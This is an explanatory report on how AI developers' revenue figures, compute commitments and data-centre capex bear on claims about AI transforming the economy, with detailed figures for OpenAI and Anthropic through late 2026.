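# AI company revenue and infrastructure spending as evidence of economic transformation

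## What can revenue and infrastructure spending tell us about AI's economic effect?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) earn money by charging for the use of their models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and do office tasks. Few companies' sales have ever grown as fast as theirs have since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Technology companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run the models, which use a growing share of American electricity.

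Investors, economists and forecasters cite AI companies' revenue and infrastructure spending when they argue about whether AI is changing how much the economy produces and how people work. Some see the start of a rapid transformation. Others see a useful technology that will spread at the usual speed, or spending that will never earn its money back. Much of the disagreement is about what the figures measure.

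### One dollar through the supply chain

Suppose a law firm pays one dollar for an AI tool that searches case law. Because the firm doesn't resell the tool, the dollar is end-user revenue, meaning what final customers pay for AI services. The tool's maker probably rents its model from a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general models. Say 60 cents of the dollar goes to Anthropic (an invented split, since such contracts are private).

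Anthropic in turn rents most of its compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, from cloud companies. This step can be based on real figures, because Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for a planned public share sale. It spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). At that rate, 33 of the 60 cents go to the cloud company and other infrastructure suppliers.

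The toolmaker, Anthropic and the cloud company have combined sales of $1.93, although the law firm paid only $1. Any estimate of end-user revenue must exclude this double counting.

A cloud company has to buy chips before the law firm's money arrives, because the chips must be running when the lawyer types a question. This purchase is capital expenditure, or capex, which means spending on assets that last more than a year, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Accountants spread the cost of each purchase over the asset's assumed useful life, and the yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. For a $100 server with an assumed life of five years, the charge is $20 a year. If the assumed life is four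 years, the charge is $25, so reported profits depend partly on a guess about how quickly chips go out of date.

The chipmaker, meanwhile, records the full $100 as revenue on delivery. Chip sales can therefore boom years before end users pay for anything, even if those users never pay enough to cover the cost. Nvidia, the leading supplier, sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) counts this figure among the signs that the boom is real. It is solid evidence of what the builders bought, but much weaker evidence about end users such as law firms.

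Developers also promise money they have not yet earned by signing compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Anthropic states in its amended prospectus that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, which gives it a reason to sign them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports total commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

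Such totals combine firm commitments with arrangements that may fall through. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it, as Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found $213.8 billion of arrangements that one party can end or that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

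Some payments skip links in this chain. Many firms and households subscribe directly to a developer's chatbot. Google trains models, designs chips and runs a cloud business, so much of its chain is inside the company. Anthropic plans to have its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Some revenue also comes from circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, describes the best-known case. In September 2025, Nvidia committed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reportedly cut the sum to $30 billion later. Under such a deal, Nvidia can receive its own money back as revenue before any end customer, such as a law firm,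 has paid for AI. The practice isn't necessarily a problem, and Boeing also finances purchases of its aircraft. It becomes one when the financing makes up for a lack of real customers rather than helping them buy sooner.

### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Developers' sales reach the public in two forms. Recognised revenue is the sales a company books for a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, takes recent sales, usually one month's, and scales them up to a year:

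run rate = 12 × sales in the latest month

Recognised revenue and run rate nearly agree for a company that grows slowly, but not for Anthropic. It recognised $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year, yet in July it reported a run rate above $65 billion, which Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains as current sales annualised. Both figures can be right because July's sales were much higher than those of an average spring month. But the $65 billion is what Anthropic would take in over a year if sales held at July's level, not money it had already received.

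Run rate also has no official definition. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some companies annualise revenue and others annualise bookings (orders that customers have signed). The underlying revenue can also be quite different for two developers with identical customers, depending on how they count sales made through cloud platforms. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI books only its own share of the price of these sales, while Anthropic books all of it.

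### What each figure can measure

Revenue measures what buyers will pay at today's prices. You and Bye value it as real-world evidence of how useful the models are, which seems partly right, since companies do not usually keep paying large sums for tools that don't help them. But the price is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. A law firm may buy a tool that its lawyers hardly open, or one that saves them hours worth fifty times the fee. Falling prices make revenue an even less reliable guide. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, while use of its models went up.

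Capex reflects what executives expect from AI and some fear of falling behind rivals. Goswami models the decision to invest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Outcomes score from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If the rival invests heavily, investing scores 2 and holding back scores 1. If the rival holds back, investing scores 4 and holding back scores 3. Each company therefore does better by investing, whatever the other does, but both then score 2 instead of the 3 they would have scored if both had held back. The scores are assumptions, so the model proves nothing about any actual company. But it shows how executives who privately doubt the returns could still invest heavily, so high capex is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears.

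Electricity use shows that machines are running, which order books and press releases cannot establish. But training models and serving customers both use power, so electricity use does not show how much of the computing is for customers. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third went to serving customers and most went to research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

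None of these is a measure of output, the value of the goods and services an economy produces, or of productivity, which is output per hour of work. If the law firm in the earlier example cancels an older database to pay for the AI tool, AI revenue rises by a dollar, but the economy may produce no more than before. If the tool lets its lawyers handle twice as many cases in the same hours, productivity rises sharply, but AI revenue still rises by only a dollar. You and Bye leave open the exact relation between AI revenue and gross domestic product. They argue only that an industry with sales above $10 trillion a year could not appear without dramatic effects, which is reasonable but applies to an industry many times the present size.

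### Three views of the same figures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies. They base their argument on three stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the products and change their work to suit them. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion.

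Diffusion itself has slow parts. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides it into early adoption and adaptation. Individuals tend to change their habits slowly but predictably. Institutional change is much less certain because it may require new structures or laws, which often need many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious costs. They also write that they expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", though their view is often misread as depending on AI progress stalling. Because they expect gradual effects either way, the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against their view.

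People who expect rapid transformation think AI will automate much of cognitive work within years and change how the whole economy grows. The best-known statement of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose writers include Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to deploying AI lie outside the AI systems themselves, so designing better systems cannot remove them.

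You and Bye describe an economic version of the rapid view but do not commit to it. In this view, other technology industries mature and run out of new customers, but AI may be on a path to automate the entire economy. Better models would bring in revenue, which would buy the compute to make even better models. If revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, though they call this extrapolation very naive. They take just as seriously the possibility that coding tools caused a one-time spurt and that growth will now slow.

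The overinvestment view is that AI spending exceeds what future revenue can repay, regardless of the technology's long-run value. Sreenivasan (2026), in *The AI Financial Bubble Is For Real*, calls the boom a bubble of "cash flow, capital expenditure and risk" and doubts that OpenAI can earn enough from ordinary consumers to sustain its spending. Sreenivasan also thinks the technology is here to stay and threatens hundreds of millions of jobs.

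People often put this view in terms of a bubble, which is a narrower idea. In financial economics, as Wang and Chen explain, an asset's price can be split in two:

P = F + B

F is the value today of the cash the asset should earn, discounted for time and risk. B is the bubble, the part of the price that rests on hopes of reselling for more. Overinvestment can happen without a bubble, because a company with sensibly priced shares can still build a data centre that loses money. A steep rise in prices and spending does not show whether there is a bubble, because booms and bubbles look much the same while they are happening. The analyst Azeem Azhar, whose framework Fortune (2025) described, distinguishes them by whether earnings eventually catch up. In late 2025 he judged that AI was not yet in a bubble.

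### Whether the technology succeeds and whether the investors do

In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published a note titled "Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?" The title combines two questions that can have different answers: whether AI changes the economy, and whether the people now paying for chips and data centres earn a fair return.

Goswami separates them in a matrix, with the progress of AI capabilities on one side and the arrival of revenue on the other. Capability is an awkward stand-in for economic change, however, because models can improve for years before firms reorganise around them, a lag that Goswami treats as a further variable. With economic change in its place, the combinations look like this:

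| | Today's investments pay off | Today's investments lose money |
|---|---|---|
| **AI changes the economy** | AI does much of the world's office work, and developers charge enough for it to cover their compute contracts. | AI does much of the world's office work, but cheap rival models hold prices down and the builders never recover their costs. |
| **AI changes the economy little** | Coding and customer-service tools keep two or three developers profitable while most firms work as before. | Models stop improving, customers cut back, and half-used data centres sell for a fraction of their cost. |

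The outcome in the top right-hand box has happened before. Goswami recounts that Britain's railway investors of the 1840s expected dividends of 10% and received about 2%, but the country gained a national network.

Delay alone can put an investor in that position. If customers arrive at once, the $100 server with a five-year life must bring in about $26 a year after running costs to give an investor a 10% annual return. If customers take two years to arrive, the same server has only three years left to earn and must bring in about $49 a year. The normal-technology view and the overinvestment view can therefore both be true, because AI can prove useful but more slowly than its financing allows. Goswami thinks this is the most likely near-term danger.

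The rapid-transformation view is also compatible with heavy losses. If open models, which anyone can download and run, stay close behind the best commercial ones, most of the gain from automation could go to the law firm and its clients. Losses would also fall unevenly. Wang and Chen argue for judging chips, clouds, models and applications separately, because one layer can be sound while another is overpriced. A chipmaker that has already collected its $100 can profit from a data centre that ruins its owner. A hyperscaler can cover the losses from a bad investment with its other profits, but a developer with fixed compute bills and customers who can leave is much less able to absorb them. The bankruptcy of a large AI developer would therefore be good evidence about its contracts and prices, but weak evidence about whether law firms had changed how they work.

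## How fast is AI developers' revenue growing?

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion, up from $30 billion in January. You and Bye put the same total at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. The combined run rate therefore roughly tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year. Growth sped up over this period, although it normally slows as a company gets bigger. It has slowed since August, but how much depends heavily on which figures one uses.

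The two companies are a reasonable stand-in for frontier developers. You and Bye think they make up most of the market and that every other specialised model developer earns less than $1 billion a year. The main gap is Google, which runs its models inside products such as Search, where nobody pays for them separately. When Epoch AI tried to estimate Google's AI sales for 2023 and 2024 from web traffic and app downloads, it had to allow for Google earning anywhere from a fifth to five times as much per user as its rivals.

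### The figures since 2023

OpenAI's public revenue figures come from executives, leaks and reporters' sources. In press reports gathered by Epoch AI, OpenAI's run rate was about $210 million at the start of 2023, just before it began charging for ChatGPT, and $1.6 billion at the end of that year. In a later Epoch AI analysis, it was $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion in August 2025. The difference between the two figures for the end of 2023 shows roughly how imprecise the early reports are.

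OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) gives a more exact figure of $21.4 billion for the end of 2025. By mid-August 2026, the company was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026).

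Figures for recognised revenue are patchier. FutureSearch (2025) gives $1 billion for 2023 and $3.7 billion for 2024. The audited total for 2025 was $13.07 billion. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that this figure became public through the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified it. For 2026, Gizmodo relays $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second, and The Next Web reported in November that third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion.

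Anthropic's revenue is better documented. The company announced several of its run rates itself, and its prospectus of 26 October 2026, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, gives recognised revenue up to June. According to its cover, the information in the prospectus "is not complete and may be changed". An amendment a week later added third-quarter revenue, which is unaudited according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists the revenue from both filings and adds the firm's own estimate of the October run rate.

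In the table, run rates are yearly, while a quarter's recognised revenue covers only three months.

| Period | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Recognised | about $1 billion | – |
| October 2023 | Run rate | $1.3 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | Recognised | $3.7 billion | – |
| Around the end of 2024 | Run rate | $6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2025 | Recognised | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
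| End of 2025 | Run rate | $21.4 billion | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | Run rate | over $25 billion | $14 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Recognised | $5.7 billion | $4.73 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Recognised | $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion |
| July–August 2026 | Run rate | about $40 billion | over $65 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Recognised | about $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
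| October–November 2026 | Run rate | about $50 billion | about $80 billion (Sacra's estimate) |

The accounts in Anthropic's prospectus are consistent with its earlier revenue announcements. In April 2026 the company said its run rate had passed $30 billion, and Zitron was very sceptical. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) replied that such numbers appear in fundraising announcements, that lying to investors would be securities fraud, and that the prospectus would reveal the real figures anyway. First-quarter sales of $4.73 billion come to $19 billion a year, which is between the run rates of $9 billion at the end of December and $30 billion in early April. Second-quarter sales come to $46 billion a year, which is between April's $30 billion and July's $65 billion. This rules out large fabrications, though it doesn't prove that every announcement was exact.

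### How developers calculate run rate

The simple definition, twelve times the latest month, is close to what both companies do but not quite right. Willison (2026) quotes a fuller version from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who had it from an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic's method:

run rate = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* describes much the same calculation for both companies, except that only Anthropic treats subscriptions separately. The calculation multiplies by 13 because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days. Unlike a calendar month, a 28-day period always contains four of each day of the week, which matters when most customers work on weekdays.

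For example, if Anthropic sold $4.2 billion of usage in 28 days and $0.9 billion of subscriptions in a month, its run rate would be 13 × 4.2 + 12 × 0.9, or $65.4 billion. These sales figures are invented, but the total is close to July's.

The subscription half of this sum is more predictable than the usage half. A subscriber on a $20 plan will probably pay $20 again next month, but a customer who pays by usage is charged for each token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes, and may use ten times as many tokens in one month as in the next. Usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The formula multiplies one period's usage revenue by thirteen, even though these customers can leave at any time and haven't committed to buying more.

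In an extreme case that Willison found, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a single month because it forgot to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. A run rate multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so that mistake would add $6 billion, about an eighth of the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic announced in the same month. The story rests on one anonymous source and may be exaggerated, but any customer's one-time spending inflates a run rate in the same way, such as when a company pays to convert all its old software.

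Zitron also objects, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, that annualised revenue is based on a single month and can hide a weaker month just before or after it. He guesses that subscriptions dip in summer, outside the academic year, but admits he cannot prove it. Companies also choose when to announce a run rate, and they have an incentive to pick a good month.

For a fast-growing company, though, the larger error is usually that the run rate understates future revenue. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion and then made $33.2 billion in sales over the next nine months. In the spring of 2026, Semafor published a calculation that compared OpenAI's run rate of about $25 billion with its $21 billion from the year before and put growth for 2026 at 19%. The calculation assumed that a rate measured early in the year would hold until December, but OpenAI had doubled it by September.

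### Why the two companies' figures differ

If a customer buys $100 of model use through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI would record only $20 of a $100 sale through Microsoft's Azure, because its share there is 20%, according to The Decoder.

Accountants call Anthropic's method gross and OpenAI's method net. American accounting rules allow both, depending on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the party that controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product. An agent, which only arranges someone else's sale, records just its cut as revenue. Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon sells Claude, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal when Azure sells GPT models. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, interviewed in Axios' *Anthropic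 and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), sees nothing improper in this and says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

The difference led to a large public error in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Other outlets repeated the figure. Nine days later, Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that the real figure was $50 billion. Investors had wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's, so someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue by adding the partners' share. OpenAI told investors that its September run rate was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters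 story published by KSL.

Both the $70 billion and $50 billion figures are correct, but they use different counting methods. OpenAI counted August's $40 billion net, so comparing it with the $70 billion mixes the two methods and shows growth of 75% in about six weeks. Comparing it with the $50 billion, which is also net, shows growth of about 25%, which is still very fast.

The adjustment is also much bigger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Counting gross raises OpenAI's figure by 40%. Counting net would lower Anthropic's by only 6–10%, according to an estimate given to Axios by a source who knows the company's finances. Different contracts probably explain the gap. OpenAI leaves out 80 cents of every dollar that Azure customers spend on its models, while Anthropic's partners seem to keep a much smaller share of each sale. If the whole $20 billion came from Azure on those terms, Azure customers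 were spending about $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models, equal to half of OpenAI's reported run rate.

You and Bye's total of $105 billion adds a gross figure to a net one, as they point out. With both companies on a net basis, the total would be about $100 billion. With both on a gross basis, it would be nearer $120 billion, if OpenAI's partner sales were in the same proportion in August as in September. The gross figure is closer to what customers pay, but adding up gross revenue across the industry can double-count the Azure sales, because Microsoft books them too.

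Whether a developer reports revenue gross or net has little effect on its growth rate, as long as it keeps to one method and its mix of sales stays stable. If a growing share of its sales comes through cloud partners, its revenue will grow faster measured gross than net.

### The slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic's quarterly accounts give the clearest view of the change, because they contain no extrapolation. Sacra gives revenue for the whole of 2025 and for its first nine months, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives it for the first half, so the last two quarters of 2025 follow by subtraction. The final column of the table shows how many times revenue would multiply if the quarter's growth continued for a year:

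yearly pace = (this quarter's revenue ÷ last quarter's revenue)⁴

| Quarter | Anthropic's recognised revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.39 billion | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 47% | 4.7-fold |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | 29-fold |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold |

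Anthropic's annualized quarterly growth fell from 36-fold to 4.6-fold, but its third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The year-on-year figure is higher because it includes growth from all four quarters, two of which were very fast. Even if sales had not grown at all between the second and third quarters, they would still have been more than eight times those of a year before. Year-on-year growth is therefore a poor guide to current growth, and headline figures based on it will look very high well into 2027.

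The yearly pace exaggerates one-off events because it raises the quarterly growth ratio to the fourth power. Nolan reported price cuts and discounts worth about $600 million. Adding that money back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47% to 52%, and the yearly pace from 4.6-fold to 5.3-fold. Price cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown.

The table also shows that Anthropic's revenue grew at the same 47% rate in the last quarter of 2025, from a base about one-eighth the size. This fits You and Bye's suggestion that better coding tools, which arrived around the end of 2025, gave sales a single large boost. They see a precedent in ChatGPT, which increased OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. Three quarters are too few to confirm the pattern, but growth also slowed in dollar terms, from $6.8 billion added in the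 second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, so the larger base alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

Most of Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter seems to have come at the very start. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) dates from mid-August, and You and Bye place the $65 billion run rate at the end of July. Three months of sales at that rate would total $16.25 billion, and Anthropic booked only 4% more. If the run rate and the booked revenue count the same sales, revenue in August and September ran at about $69 billion a year, barely above July. Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the end of October would then mean growth picked up again.

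Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also expected a recovery in the fourth quarter. He attributes the weak summer mainly to the products: customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage drops in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Another possible cause is a shortage of computing capacity. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more than cloud providers would supply, which would limit how much it could sell. The accounts don't show how much each cause contributed, though the causes have very different implications for 2027.

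If customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the two companies' combined sales growth should have slowed less than Anthropic's alone, and it did. Based on the press figures for OpenAI, combined recognised revenue was about $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. Combined growth fell from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, while Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to about 49% over the same period. OpenAI told investors that sales had accelerated after it launched its GPT-5.6 models, according to Gizmodo.

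OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled, ending November at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. Its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal got the revenue figure from unnamed sources. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had responded by saying it is "rapidly growing".

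The reply and the report can both be true, because recognised revenue lags behind run rate. If OpenAI's sales stay at their September rate of $50 billion a year through the end of December, it will book about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

Part of the pause may come from OpenAI accidentally undercharging most users for its GPT-6.2 models, which launched on 17 November. Subscribers used up their allowances more slowly, so they had less need to buy extra. OpenAI employee Tibo Sottiaux announced the fix on 25 November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. The error could have held down sales in late November, but it can't explain October. Rounding may also hide some growth. A rise from $49 billion to $51 billion could be described as "largely unchanged" and still amount to 27% a year.

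In April, Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's growth had begun to slow as Claude and Google's Gemini took market share, but five months later OpenAI's run rate was twice as high. This is a reason not to conclude too quickly from two flat months in the autumn that the boom has ended.

Growth is better judged against a longer trend than against the previous quarter. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's run rate since it first reached $1 billion. It estimated that OpenAI's run rate was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and projected that both would reach about $43 billion in August 2026. OpenAI reached that level almost on schedule, but Anthropic was already at $65 billion by then. The same trends would put OpenAI at about $60 billion by the end of November and Anthropic at about $70 billion by the end of October. OpenAI has fallen below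 its trend, while Anthropic, if Sacra is right, remains above its own even after slowing down.

The two developers' combined revenue run rate was roughly $130 billion in late autumn, up from $105 billion in August. At that pace, it would reach two to three times its size in a year, the slowest growth since at least 2023. This growth figure depends heavily on Sacra's estimate, and fourth-quarter accounts could easily change it.

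### Comparison with earlier fast-growing companies

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found only seven American companies in the past fifty years whose yearly sales had risen from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years, The Decoder reports. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029.

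A tenfold rise in seven years is equivalent to growth of 39% a year. OpenAI booked about $22 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and another $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter would bring the year to about $35 billion, or 2.7 times its 2025 total. Anthropic sold $4.6 billion in 2025 and will sell more than $50 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. That would take it past $10 billion and halfway to $100 billion in one calendar year. Recording revenue gross raises the total slightly, but reducing it by 10% would make no important difference.

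The comparison does favour the AI companies in one respect, because Epoch AI's list contains only companies that reached $100 billion. It leaves out any that grew just as fast through their first $10 billion or $30 billion and then stalled. OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced the listed companies' early growth but have not yet reached $100 billion themselves.

OpenAI's revenue growth could slow a great deal and still break the seven-year record. From $35 billion in 2026, its revenue would need to grow by 42% a year to reach $100 billion in 2029, four years after it was $13 billion. That rate is only slightly higher than Tesla and Meta averaged over their seven years, and far lower than OpenAI's growth in any full year since it began to charge for ChatGPT. But it is also far higher than OpenAI's growth between September and November.

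## Who is paying for AI, and what is it worth to them?

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI gets most of its revenue from households. Morningstar puts the business share of Anthropic's sales at about 80%. *Meet the father of Claude*, a blog post by the investment firm InterCapital, puts it at about 85% and describes OpenAI's mix as roughly the reverse. OpenAI may have moved towards businesses since then, if Mills is right that its business sales more than doubled between July and September 2026.

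### What customers buy

Anthropic sells no advertising (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). Advertising matters far more to Google and Meta, which put models into products that most people use for free. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, but the revenue totals reporters have obtained do not list advertising income separately.

The largest business use is writing software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects software from general instructions), passed a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to InterCapital. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total run rate in February, which was $14 billion. Coding's total share was higher, because toolmakers such as Cursor also buy Claude by the token and resell it to programmers.

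Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI purchases by more than 85,000 American businesses. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, its lead economist Kharazian (2026) reports that engineering teams made 72% of the October 2026 AI purchases that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support made 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian doubts that support work will bring AI developers as much money as coding has, because a customer-service chatbot can often run on a cheaper model. Start-ups and technology firms are overrepresented among Ramp's clients, so engineering's share is probably lower among American businesses in general.

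Most of this use happens while staff are at work. In the third quarter of 2026, Sundays accounted for 6.3% of a week's tokens, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and close to their 6.5% share of ordinary card payments. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on a Sunday. Kharazian (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that employees still start and supervise most of the work. It seems right that employees start most of it, but an agent can work for hours on a Tuesday after a single instruction, so the weekly pattern doesn't show how much of the work the employee still does.

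### How concentrated the revenue is

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026. According to Sacra, they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other $9.2 billion, an average of about $230 each, which is close to the cost of a $20 monthly subscription for a year. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that a year earlier, about 950 customers had spent at least $100,000.

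More than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million, and about 250 of those spent over $10 million, according to Franzen. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* had put the number above $1 million at just over 1,000, twice as many as two months before. The roughly 10,000 customers who spent between $100,000 and $1 million cannot have spent more than $10 billion together, so the 1,900 who spent more must have supplied at least $16 billion, or about 45% of all revenue.

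Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it used to. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), citing Reuters. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer rival models. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, though the top five together still accounted for about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies nearly 30% in the first half.

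Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The buyers are the cloud companies' customers, so for this revenue Anthropic depends on the three companies to sell its products, not to buy them.

Azhar (2026) judges in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that customer concentration is not a major issue. That may understate the risk, because thousands of separate customers can still be alike. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, whose spending tends to move together. The typical firm in this top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee on AI in October, a rate of $122,000 a year, compared with $16.32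 per employee at the median firm.

Spending varies almost as much among individual users. On Anthropic's enterprise plan, employees who did not use Claude Code cost their companies less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

Monthly changes in spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% deserve little weight. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the company first put July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it to about $8,000 as late transactions came in. By November, SaaStr was quoting $9,873 for the same month. These revisions are larger than the summer decline that commentators were trying to explain.

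The available figures don't show exactly how much revenue comes from start-ups and other AI companies, but the share is probably large. A venture-funded start-up pays for AI largely with investors' money, so it may spend less when funding falls, even if the tools work well. If the investor is also the AI supplier, the arrangement becomes circular financing. Some other AI companies are customers that suppliers don't want. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a very large number of queries. Anthropic will lose this revenue if it blocks those customers.

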